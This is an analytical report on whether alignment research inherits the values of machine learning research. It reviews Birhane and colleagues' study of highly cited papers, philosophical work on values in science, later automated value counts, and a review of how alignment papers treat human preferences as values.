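# The values encoded in machine learning research and whether alignment research inherits them

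## What it means for research to encode values

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with what their developers, users or people at large intend or value. Most of it now takes place within machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, and uses that field's methods, conferences and tests. Alignment researchers spend a good deal of time on what a machine ought to value, but some critics think alignment research carries values of its own that nobody in the field has examined. They claim that it has inherited the priorities of machine learning research, and that this distorts its aims. This report calls that the inheritance claim.

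Much of the argument depends on a few tools for training language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then usually apply preference tuning. They collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for the judges by giving any answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

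Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether a method worked. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community uses to measure how well a model does a specific task. An example is a set of a thousand exam questions, scored by the share that a model answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by votes. When the ranking is based on paired comparisons, researchers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers one model's answer to the other's.

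### Reading a value off a text

The phrase "encoded values" comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021, presented at a conference in 2022). They read one hundred highly cited machine learning papers sentence by sentence and found praise for performance more often than for anything else. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they define a value of an entity as a property that people consider desirable for that kind of entity, such as speed in an antelope.

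*Values in Science* (1983), by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, gives the example of speed in a wild antelope, which is desirable because it helps the animal survive. Similarly, sharpness is desirable in a knife because people use knives to cut. The same property might not be desirable in a different kind of thing. In research, an encoded value is a property that the work treats as desirable, either explicitly or through what it measures and praises.

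McMullin also distinguishes two kinds of value judgement. For example, evaluating means asking how fast a particular antelope is. Valuing means asking whether speed should be prized at all, and why it should be prized over strength. The results table in a machine learning paper reports evaluations. Choosing the table's columns means valuing some properties over others, but Birhane and colleagues observe that papers typically present performance as intrinsic to the field and so don't argue for that choice.

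An annotator would find six values in this invented sentence, which is typical of abstracts: "We propose a new tuning method that beats the strongest published baseline on three benchmarks while using half as many human labels." The words "propose a new" present the work as novel, and "beats the strongest published baseline" emphasizes performance. The comparison with an earlier method also connects the paper to past work. Using three benchmarks rather than one suggests that the method generalizes. "Half as many human labels" is a claim of efficiency, and because the claims are numerical, the annotator would also mark quantitative evidence. The sentence doesn't mention who supplied the labels or who would be better off if the method spread, but the annotator would have to read the rest of the paper before marking those concerns as absent.

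Reading papers this way, we learn more about a community than about any individual's convictions. Researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers from their own field, under a tight page limit, so Birhane and colleagues take the papers to reveal what authors believe the community values. A researcher who worries a great deal about harm may leave it out because it earns no credit with reviewers. The paper would then encode performance and nothing about harm, and younger researchers would still learn from it what a successful paper looks like.

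### Three things called values

People in this debate use "values" to mean at least three things, and an argument that switches between them can seem stronger than it is. The first is what researchers prize in a paper, such as performance or novelty. The second is the interests the work serves, meaning who gains money, power or safety from it. The third is the human values an AI system ought to respect, such as honesty or a user's wish for privacy.

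The inheritance claim is about both what researchers prize and whose interests this serves, and the people who benefit most may not be the researchers themselves. A small university group may prize efficiency because it cannot afford much computing, while the firms with the largest data centres gain most from the result because they can run the cheaper method at a far greater scale. Birhane and colleagues argue more generally that machine learning researchers define and apply their top values in ways that tend to centralize power. A tally of praised properties can make this claim about consequences plausible, but establishing it would also require evidence about who takes up the methods and what they do with them.

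Alignment researchers have to take some view of human values, even if they never state it in their papers. Those who tune a model on paired judgements assume that such judgements reveal what people value, at least well enough for the purpose. Those who build an honesty benchmark assume that its questions detect honesty. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. They would rather talk about values than ethics because, they argue, values are always relative to somebody, so researchers have to say whose values they mean.

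What alignment researchers value in research could influence what they take human values to be. Researchers in a field that rewards quick numerical comparison have a motive to favour accounts of human values that produce numbers. Whether alignment researchers have acted on that motive is an empirical question.

### Value-free science and the cost of error

One natural reply is that performance, generalization and efficiency are only marks of good technical work and raise no moral or political question. Philosophers of science have debated this kind of reply since the mid-twentieth century. They distinguish epistemic values, which bear on whether a claim is true or well supported, from non-epistemic values, which are moral, social or political.

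The standard list of epistemic values comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's 1973 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. A good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful of new findings. No formula combines these values, and each is vague enough for competent people to apply it differently, so two scientists can share all five and still choose different theories without either making a mistake. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy explained the broad pattern of planetary motion more simply than Ptolemy's, with one circle per planet instead of two, but it took no less labour to compute a planet's position, which was astronomers' everyday work. It also contradicted the accepted physics of falling stones.

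Defenders of the ideal of value-free science accepted that moral and social values have a role in research, as the philosopher Heather Douglas explains in her handbook chapter *Values in Science*. These values may influence which projects scientists take up and which experiments they refuse to do. But when scientists decide what the evidence supports, they may rely only on epistemic values. By this standard, a researcher may build a detector of abusive messages for moral reasons, as long as morality plays no part in deciding whether the detector works.

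In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientific inference cannot be free of values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

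Anyone who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers faces the same decision. If it gives none in 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident, by a standard calculation, that the true rate is below about one in a hundred. Lowering that bound to one in ten thousand takes roughly 30,000 trials without a single dangerous answer. The tester can't decide from the data alone whether 300 trials are enough, because that depends on what one dangerous answer could do and on the drawbacks of extra trials and delay.

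Some philosophers objected that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, since they could report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so scientists must still judge whether the evidence is sufficient, just at an earlier step. This reply is perhaps too quick, since a careful report of uncertainty does leave part of the decision to someone else. But the objection hardly applies when researchers state in an abstract that one method outperforms another, because they have then accepted a hypothesis instead of reporting its probability.

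Another objection, from McMullin, is that accepting a theory in pure science means judging it the best supported or most promising of those available, which commits nobody to an action. On this view, whether a drug is toxic for a patient is a narrower question than whether to give it to her, and only the decision to give it involves life and death. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replied that this overlooks scientists' authority, since other people act on what they affirm. It also overlooks the risky choices scientists make long before they accept or reject a theory, when they choose a method, label their data and pick background assumptions. The people who later use the result may never learn of these choices.

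Douglas's main example, which she takes up again in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many of the rats had liver cancer. A pathologist judging a doubtful slide can make two kinds of error. If she calls healthy tissue cancerous, dioxin looks more dangerous than it is and regulators may impose needless burdens. If she misses a cancer, dioxin looks safer than it is and people may drink it. Better technique can reduce the doubt, but while some remains, a rule for handling it will favour one error over the other, even if nobody chose the rule with that in mind.

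In Douglas's account, values have an indirect role in inference. They help to set how much evidence a claim needs, but they never count as evidence for it. For example, wanting dioxin to be harmless is not a reason to believe that it is.

The dispute between McMullin and Douglas is narrower for alignment research, because McMullin was defending theoretical science and expressly set aside decisions in applied fields such as medicine and engineering. Alignment research is largely applied, and its results bear on which models companies release and with what safeguards. Even on McMullin's view, someone in that process has to weigh the consequences of error. The remaining question is whether the researcher should do this or whoever acts on the research. Douglas's point about hidden early choices supports leaving it to the researcher, at least for the choices no one else can see.

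McMullin was also confident because other scientists repeat experiments and extend theories, and he expected this continual testing to sift out ambition, ideology and other non-epistemic influences in the long run. The argument is good when each test makes new observations. It is weaker when tests reuse old data, because repeating them may not expose flaws in the data they share. Birhane and colleagues point out that machine learning papers sometimes reuse the same datasets for years or decades.

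### Whether the two kinds of value come apart

Rudner and Douglas largely accept the usual distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values, and argue about what part non-epistemic values may play in scientific reasoning. Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, doubts the distinction itself. She compares Kuhn's list with one she draws from feminist writing on science: empirical adequacy (agreement with the data), novelty, respect for differences among the things under study, mutual influence over one-way control, applicability to human needs, and the diffusion of power. The lists share only empirical adequacy. Longino argues that no one has justified calling the rest of Kuhn's list epistemic and the rest of the feminist list political.

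Longino's clearest case is simplicity. Economists often treat a household as a single actor whose interests are those of its head, which makes the model simpler but leaves out the separate interests of wives, children and elderly parents. If a more complicated model that includes conflict within the household fits the data equally well, rejecting it for its complexity requires some reason to think that simple theories are more likely to be true. Longino thinks this depends on a metaphysical belief about the universe that few people could defend. Without that belief, the preference for simplicity has a political effect even though it is presented as a technical criterion.

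She thinks the political effect of the traditional virtues depends on the setting, so they need not always do harm, and simplicity might be harmless in another society. This makes her view more plausible but harder to apply, because it supports no general verdict on generalization or efficiency. Each case requires looking at what the preference does in a given field. Douglas finds such arguments largely persuasive but still uses the distinction as a reminder of which goals a value mainly serves in a particular context. It is useful for little more than that when reading machine learning papers.

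### Accuracy as a test case

If any value is purely epistemic, accuracy should be. Longino includes it in her rival list as empirical adequacy. Kuhn thought it the most nearly decisive of his five values, but found that it seldom settles a choice between theories by itself. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory could not. Each theory was more accurate about some observations, so chemists had to decide for which observations accuracy mattered more.

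A machine learning model is accurate only by some metric on some data, as Birhane and colleagues point out. The usual metric averages over individual predictions and gives each case the same weight, which can hide poor performance on a smaller group. In a hypothetical test set, 900 cases come from one group of people and 100 from another. Model X is right on 95 per cent of the first group's cases and 50 per cent of the second's, while model Y is right on 90 per cent of both. Model X has the higher average accuracy, at 90.5 per cent compared with 90 per cent for model Y.

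| How the average is weighted | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every case counts equally | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Each group counts equally | 72.5% | 90.0% |

Model X is better when each case has equal weight, and a paper could report it as an advance, but it is far worse when each group has equal weight. Both averages correctly summarize the same predictions. Choosing between them requires deciding whose errors matter and how much, and a researcher who uses the default weighting is also making that choice.

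Dataset labels also define what counts as a right answer. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a finding that some of the most commonly used datasets have an average labelling error rate of 3.3 per cent, with rates of up to 10 per cent in some of them. When two models differ by half a point, errors on that scale could decide which one scores higher. Someone could correct these errors, but many of the questions that interest alignment researchers may have no correct label. Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy by counting how often it ranks two answers in the same order as a human judge did, on comparisons it has not seen before. If one judge prefers a blunt answer and another prefers a gentle one, but the dataset records only the first judge's choice, a reward model that ranks the gentle answer higher is marked wrong.

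## What one hundred highly cited machine learning papers prize

Researchers who weight every case equally, or who accept a single label as the right answer, rarely defend these choices in print. Birhane and colleagues examined which properties machine learning researchers do present as desirable, and whether any of them concern the people their work affects. They drew their hundred papers from NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), two annual conferences that they consider the most prestigious of the field's long-running ones.

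The study's 2021 preprint counts 67 values and lists researchers' own understanding among the six most frequent. The version published in 2022, which is the one to use, counts 59 and has quantitative evidence in the top six instead.

### How the team chose and read the papers

The team used Semantic Scholar, an online database of scientific papers, to find the most cited papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The later two years were the most recent available when they started, and they added the earlier two to avoid mistaking a short-lived trend for a lasting priority. They argue that heavily cited papers both reflect a field's values and shape them.

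The researchers annotated the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, but not the methods or results. They noted which values each sentence expressed. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm, and recorded who employed and funded its authors.

The researchers started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice if an author mentioned one. They then annotated ten randomly chosen papers, added a value whenever a sentence praised something not yet on the list, and discussed the results until everyone agreed. They annotated the full set in much the same way and ended up with 75 values. Many of these were similar, so they combined some for the main analysis and report 59. For instance, "performance"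 also covers accuracy and state-of-the-art results (those that beat every earlier system on a test), and "efficiency" combines eight values, including speed, low cost and needing fewer labels.

An appendix to the study reproduces a hundred annotated sentences, which show how much the annotators read into a few words. In one, the researchers state only that a method has a linear convergence rate, meaning roughly that its error shrinks by a constant factor with each step. The annotators found four values in that sentence: building on recent work, efficiency, quantitative evidence and theoretical guarantees. They also marked generalization in two sentences where researchers say that they do not study how their models perform on new data. This is defensible, since researchers seldom mention omitting something unless they think it is wanted, but it means that the counts reflect what researchers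 treat as worth having, whether or not they achieved it.

### How far the annotators agreed

Pairs of annotators read 40 per cent of the papers so that the team could check how consistent its judgements were.

| What the annotators judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which values appear in the text | Raw agreement | 87.0% |
| Which values appear in each paper | Fuzzy Fleiss' kappa | 0.45 |
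| How well a paper connects to a societal need | Weighted Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 |
| How far a paper discusses possible harm | Weighted Fleiss' kappa | 0.79 |
| Which values are more common than others | Kendall's W | 0.80 |

Raw agreement of 87 per cent sounds high, but most of the 75 values are absent from any given sentence, so two annotators would agree much of the time even if they marked values at random. Kappa corrects for this:

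kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators each mark a value as present in a tenth of cases. By chance, they would both say yes in 1 per cent of cases and both say no in 81 per cent, so they would agree 82 per cent of the time. If they actually agreed 90 per cent of the time, kappa would be 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. The fuzzy version allows for items with several labels, and the team describes its result of 0.45 as moderate.

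The weighted version suits graded scales because it treats disagreements between neighbouring grades as less serious than those between distant ones. The team calls both of its weighted results substantial. But only two of the hundred papers ended up above the lowest grade for harm, so a disagreement over a single paper could have changed the harm result considerably.

Kendall's W measures how closely rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The annotators scored 0.80, so they largely agreed on which values were common and which were rare. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that performance ranks near the top, but less confident about whether a particular paper expresses a value such as simplicity.

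These annotators had also worked together for more than a year and discussed their decisions regularly. Their agreement shows that they applied a shared scheme consistently, but another team might have devised a different one. Birhane and colleagues accept this, although they expect others would find the same top values.

### What the authors praise

Performance appears in 96 per cent of the papers, generalization in 89 per cent, building on past work in 88 per cent, quantitative evidence in 85 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. No paper mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the annotators looked for ethical principles from the start.

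These percentages measure how widespread a value is, not how much weight authors give it. A paper that praises efficiency once counts as much as a paper devoted to it. This makes the absence of a value more informative, because a single sentence about justice would have been enough for a paper to be counted.

The annotators weren't strict about ethical language either. They applied the label "beneficence", the principle of doing good, to a sentence in one paper about a training technique's "beneficial effect" on test results, and to a sentence in another about the "benefits" of a numerical method. Both sentences describe technical advantages rather than doing good to anyone.

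Some of the top values would appear in almost any science. Birhane and colleagues note that many academic fields emphasize novelty, and researchers everywhere cite earlier work. The team did not annotate papers from other fields, so we cannot tell from its counts which of these values are specific to machine learning.

### The needs and harms they mention

The team graded each paper on two scales of four levels.

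| Level | Connection to a societal need | Papers | Treatment of possible harm | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No mention of a need | 68% | No mention of harm | 98% |
| Second | States a need without justifying the connection | 17% | Mentions harm without discussing it | 1% |
| Third | States a need and somewhat justifies the connection | 11% | Discusses harm | 1% |
| Highest | States a need and rigorously justifies the connection | 4% | Deepens readers' understanding of harm | 0% |

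The study's abstract reports the often-quoted figure that 15 per cent of the papers justify how they connect to a societal need. This combines the 11 per cent that give some justification with the 4 per cent that give a rigorous one. Another 17 per cent name a need without explaining the connection, so we shouldn't conclude that 85 per cent of the papers ignore society. Birhane and colleagues also list every paper's grades by name, and only 12 papers in that list are graded as giving some or rigorous justification, a discrepancy too small to affect the overall finding.

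Authors usually justify a project by starting from a broad goal and narrowing it to their own contribution. In most of these papers the goal is something other researchers need, such as understanding why a training technique works or handling larger datasets. Authors who start from a need outside the field tend to mention it in the introduction and then drop it. For example, they may say that a method is useful for object detection without explaining why better object detection is worth having.

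*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, a 2019 paper by Zellers and colleagues, is one of the few with the highest grade for societal need, and the only one that discusses a possible harm. It studies machine-written disinformation and finds that the best models for generating it are also the best at detecting it. The only other paper to mention harm introduces SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding. Birhane and colleagues found both discussions mostly abstract, even though they graded generously. They would have given the top grade to any discussion of harm as detailed as a paper's usual discussion of technical implications, whether or not they found it convincing.

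Twelve papers from 2018 and 2019 are closer to alignment research than the rest of the sample. Judging by their titles, they are about making models robust or about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Seven of the twelve mention a societal need, compared with about three in ten of the whole sample, but only one does more than state it. All twelve have the lowest grade for discussing the harm their own methods might do, although some introduce new ways to attack a model.

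### Companies behind the papers

The study contains two sets of corporate figures, which are easy to confuse. The first counts papers with at least one author at a company. The second also counts papers with corporate funding, so only it would include a paper written entirely at a university with a grant from Google.

| Share of papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| With an author at any company | 24% | 55% |
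| With an author at a big tech company | 13% | 47% |
| Tied to any company by affiliation or funding | 45% | 79% |
| Tied to a big tech company by affiliation or funding | 21% | 66% |

"Big tech" here means fifteen firms. Most come from an earlier study's list, which includes Google and Microsoft but also OpenAI, then far smaller than it is today. The share of papers with university ties fell to 81 per cent by 2018/19. In the same period, 79 per cent had ties to companies, so at least 60 per cent had both.

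Birhane and colleagues compare their figures with an automated count by Ahmed and Wahed, who found corporate authors on 30 per cent of ICML papers and 35 per cent of NeurIPS papers in 2019. Corporate authors are therefore more common among the most cited papers than among the conferences' papers overall. Companies may do more useful work, run experiments that others can't afford, or get more attention because of their names. Citation counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

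### From counts to a claim about power

Birhane and colleagues claim that the field's top values centralize power, meaning that they disproportionately benefit people who are already powerful and neglect the least advantaged. They argue that high performance often depends on datasets only rich institutions can collect, that generalization encourages one model for every setting, and that efficiency gains are mostly used to build larger systems. They describe the growing presence of companies as consistent with this and cite other researchers who see corporate influence as a cause.

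The claim about who benefits is an interpretation, since the counts record only what authors praise. The papers offer some support for it, because many authors present evidence that efficient methods allow larger systems and none presents evidence that these methods help groups with few resources. But those omissions don't show what happened after publication. One of the hundred papers describes PyTorch, a programming library that came largely out of Facebook. PyTorch is free, so it has helped students and small laboratories as well as Facebook, and deciding whether it concentrated power would require comparing how much each gained.

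The dates of the papers allow a rough check on the role of companies. If corporate influence had turned researchers away from societal needs, the older papers should mention such needs more often. In the team's grades, 12 of the 47 older papers (26 per cent) mention one, as do 16 of the 53 newer papers (30 per cent). The difference is too small to suggest a change in samples of this size, although corporate ties rose steeply over the same decade. It seems that researchers already justified their work mainly to one another before companies became so prominent. Companies could still have kept the habit going, or influenced which methods succeeded, and these grades would not show either.

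### Objections to the study

A method attracts thousands of citations when thousands of researchers can use it, so the team's choice of highly cited papers favours general methods over, say, a tool for one hospital's records. This may explain some of the high figure for generalization.

The team deliberately chose a non-random sample. Qualitative researchers often use purposive sampling, which means choosing documents rich in relevant information and studying them closely instead of estimating an average from a random sample. Birhane and colleagues present their findings as describing this set of papers and leave others to find out how far they generalize. This is a good answer to the complaint that the sample was not random. However, their conclusion is about machine learning as a discipline, and a purposive sample gives less support to a claim that broad.

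As a rough check on a wider set of papers, they trained simple word-based classifiers on their annotations and ran them on all papers from both conferences between 2008 and 2020. The relative frequency of the values was broadly similar, but most of the classifiers were poor, with F1 scores of about 0.5 or less. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that express the value, with recall, the share of sentences expressing the value that the classifier flags. The classifiers for performance and accuracy scored above 0.75, because authors express those values in a few standard words. When the team ran these two on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987, such language seemed to become gradually more common. They advise readers to be highly sceptical of all these results.

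Researchers may also publish their socially minded work outside NeurIPS and ICML. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (2025) studies where such work appears in natural language processing, the neighbouring field concerned with how computers handle human language. Researchers who publish with the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), are far more likely to write about a social good when they publish outside ACL venues. Less than 5 per cent of the field's social-good papers since 2020 appeared in ACL venues or adjacent ones. If machine learning researchers behave similarly, a sample from NeurIPS and ICML will understate how much they care about society, though it may still fairly represent what those two conferences reward.

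What authors state in a paper also depends on their audience. In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) interviewed ten researchers who write for more than one field. Nine said they highlight different aspects of their work for different communities, and one said that how a paper is written can determine whether reviewers accept the same results. The interviews support Birhane and colleagues' decision to treat papers as evidence about a community, not about its members' private convictions.

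All the papers predate 2020, when NeurIPS first required authors to state the broader impact of their work, so the 98 per cent figure on harm describes habits from before that rule. Birhane and colleagues mention the requirement as a sign that norms are changing, and say they want to show that the field could be different.

It is also debatable whether every paper should discuss harm. Several of the hundred contain mainly theorems or algorithms for narrow mathematical problems, such as finding the point in a certain geometric shape that is nearest to a given vector. A researcher who writes such a paper might say that any harm depends on what many other people do later, and that she has no expertise in predicting it. Birhane and colleagues list both arguments among the familiar ways of presenting research as neutral. They add that none of the papers explains why its authors could not discuss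 negative impacts, so omitting them looks like a norm that authors take for granted.

That answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because authors rarely explain why they left out something their readers don't expect. The answer is stronger for papers that do discuss benefits. About thirty of the papers mention a societal need, and only one of those also mentions a possible harm. If an author can foresee how a method will help people, it is hard to see why they couldn't also foresee its harms. The omission is hardest to excuse in contentious areas. The sample includes papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video, and none of them mentions facial surveillance or deepfakes, which other researchers had already studied at length.

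### Counting values in 226,600 abstracts

In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues extended the 2022 study to 226,600 abstracts, published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 venues and covering 32 subfields of computer science and related areas. They settled on ten values from a sample of 100 abstracts: performance, novelty, efficiency, generalizability, simplicity, understanding, usability, openness (including reproducibility), integrity (including fairness and privacy) and implications for society.

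Two of them then annotated 1,032 sentences, twelve from each venue, and the team used these to build and test a lexicon classifier for each value. A lexicon classifier looks for words and phrases from a fixed list. For example, "novel solution" signals novelty directly, while "propose a technique" implies it. F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across the ten values on sentences held back for testing. The classifiers beat language models prompted with a few examples on at least five of the values.

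Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Those in computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Authors in interdisciplinary fields such as human-computer interaction were more likely than those in traditional fields to mention openness and less likely to mention simplicity, efficiency or novelty.

So three of the six top values from 2022 also stand out in AI abstracts not chosen for their citation counts, which makes it less likely that their prominence was an accident of the earlier sample. The comparison between fields also suggests that efficiency is at least as characteristic of older branches of computing as of AI. Jiang and colleagues could not check two of the other top values, quantitative evidence and building on past work, because neither is among the ten values they studied. Their work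 also isn't a fully independent test, since they based their definition of a value on the 2022 study.

In AI subfields, mentions of seven of the ten values increased between 2013 and 2022. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that authors now state their values more clearly. That seems a better explanation than a change in priorities, because so many values rose together.

An abstract has little room for discussing harm, and Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about full papers from their data. The period they studied also ends before most research on tuning chatbots, so their data provide little evidence about the papers most relevant to whether alignment research inherits machine learning's values.

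Bhatt and colleagues built their own lexicon from Jiang and colleagues' annotated sentences and applied it to introductions instead of abstracts, covering 81,178 introductions from 11 computing communities. The mix of values in machine learning introductions was fairly similar to the average of the other communities, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Machine learning introductions had a slightly smaller share of sentences that cite numbers as evidence than the other communities, but the share varied little, which Bhatt and colleagues interpret as a sign of a strong norm.

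Their tests also show where automatic counting fails. When their classifier flagged a sentence as being about performance, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but when it flagged one as being about implications for society, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. Anyone who used it to track researchers' interest in societal needs would mostly be counting sentences flagged by mistake.

*Critical Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, an empirical study of papers from major conferences, found that researchers often evaluate only a narrow range of a model's predictive behaviour, although judging whether a model is appropriate to use would require considering a much broader range of concerns. This supports the view that a narrow notion of performance dominates the field. But neither Jiang and colleagues nor Bhatt and colleagues graded papers on their discussion of harm, so their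 larger counts cannot show whether the 98 per cent figure has fallen since 2019.

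## What alignment papers take human values to be

The nearest counterpart to the 2022 study for alignment research is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), though it addresses a different question. It examines 94 papers on value alignment to find out what their authors take human values to be. It concludes that most authors never say, and that in practice they use people's preferences as a proxy for their values.

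Birhane and colleagues (2022) recorded which qualities researchers praise, so if a paper claimed to need half as many human labels, they would mark that as efficiency. Smart and colleagues (2026) would ask whose judgements the labels record, and whether the researchers treat those judgements as values. Two papers could look alike under one scheme and different under the other, so the 2026 review doesn't replicate the 2022 study. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the 2022 scheme to alignment papers, and searches of the preprint literature found none.

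### Four seed papers and thirteen questions

The team started from four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes training software agents on people's comparisons of their behaviour, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), from OpenAI, applies the method to the language model GPT-3. The other two, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

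A search for papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite these seeds returned 576. The team ranked them by citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. Most questions offered two opposing answers, plus "not applicable" for unclear cases. The team added one of the questions, whether a paper defines values, after noticing on a first reading how few did.

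### What the authors assume

Seventy-nine per cent of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Many use "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably. This is surprising because the sample is supposed to contain only papers with values as a central concern. But it also includes papers such as *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, whose title describes only a method for fitting preferences, and it is debatable whether such a paper needs to provide a theory of value.

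*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) compares six possible goals for alignment, including instructions, intentions and preferences, and chooses values. It defines this goal as AI systems doing what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. This short definition leaves open what happens when an individual and society disagree, but it makes the paper's aim clear.

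Ninety per cent of the papers treat values as measurable, meaning that data can capture them with little loss. The data are typically paired judgements by people or, increasingly, by other models. If 70 per cent of raters pick the more candid answer, a researcher might report this as a measurement of how much people value candour. Someone who thinks values can't be measured would reply that the number leaves out what candour means to those raters.

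In 82 per cent of the papers, preferences represent values, while 9 per cent start from principles. A researcher who relies on preferences might show raters two replies to a question about a friend's illness and ask which they like better. One who starts from principles might begin with a right to privacy and ask whether each reply respects it. The two approaches can give different results, because people also have preferences that they wouldn't call values. One paper's list of preferences to optimize for includes being concise, humorous and sycophantic.

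Utility maximization appears in 87 per cent of the papers. It means rating how good each outcome is with a single number and choosing actions that make that number as high as possible. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the 87 per cent figure is unsurprising, because tuning with a reward model works this way by design.

In 91 per cent of the papers, the authors don't say which group of people they mean. By contrast, "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the OpenAI seed paper, reports that GPT-3 was aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

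The team classed the descriptions of values as "thin" in 66 per cent of the papers and "thick" in 3 per cent. A thin description treats a value as something to calculate with, such as an honesty score from one to five. A thick description places the value in a social setting, such as what honesty requires of a doctor in a community where the family usually hears a bad prognosis before the patient does.

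### How firm the figures are

Smart and colleagues report that their annotators agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average, but the 15 rows of their agreement table average about 70 per cent. The higher figure may have been measured after the annotators discussed some of their differences, though the team doesn't say so.

The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is interpreted much like kappa. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.67 to support even tentative conclusions. The highest alpha in the table is 0.43, and several are close to zero.

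Some findings are still useful despite a low alpha, because a few disagreements can lower alpha a lot when almost all papers get the same answer. A rough calculation gives a better idea of which findings hold up. The percentages seem to pool both annotators' answers. If 90 per cent of all answers were "measurable" and the annotators disagreed on 11.2 per cent of papers, both must have answered "measurable" for at least 84 per cent of papers (90 minus half of 11.2). The last column below repeats this calculation for the other findings.

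| Finding | Share | Raw agreement | Alpha | Both annotators gave this answer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values are measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.27 | 84% |
| No group of people named | 91% | 80.1% | 0.22 | 81% |
| Utility maximization | 87% | 84.2% | 0.43 | 79% |
| Preferences stand for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.37 | 75% |
| Values neither defined nor described | 79% | 75.1% | 0.25 | 67% |
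| Thin description of values | 66% | 52.8% | 0.07 | 42% |
| Values are static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.20 | 29% |

The first five findings hold for a clear majority of the sample even on this strict count. The figure for thin descriptions is much less reliable. The annotators agreed about 53 per cent of the time, which is the rate expected if they had answered at random in the proportions the team reports. This is partly due to the distinction itself. Philosophers call honesty a thick concept because the word describes conduct as well as praising it, so one annotator could call a paper thick for aiming at honesty while another called it thin for reducing honesty to a score. We can still be fairly confident that thick descriptions are rare, since the annotators hardly ever gave that answer.

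Two of the figures on human raters seem inconsistent. The team reports that 29 of the 94 papers give the number of raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers that used human raters do not. If the 29 papers are the remaining 23 per cent, then about 126 papers used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The figures would be consistent if 29 were a count of annotators' answers, with two per paper, but that is a guess. Neither figure is safe to quote until someone checks the underlying data.

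The choice of seed papers matters more than any of this. All four are about preference tuning or the assistants that companies build with it, and researchers often cite them because they are doing similar work. This partly explains why preferences dominate the sample. If the team had started from papers on machine ethics or formal logic, it would probably have found a figure well below 82 per cent. The choice of seeds is a weaker explanation for the missing definitions, because authors who write about preference tuning can still say what they mean by values and whose values they mean.

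The review is also not fully independent of earlier critics. Birhane, who led the 2022 study, is one of its six authors. The team started from the argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, so they already expected to find that fault in the papers they reviewed.

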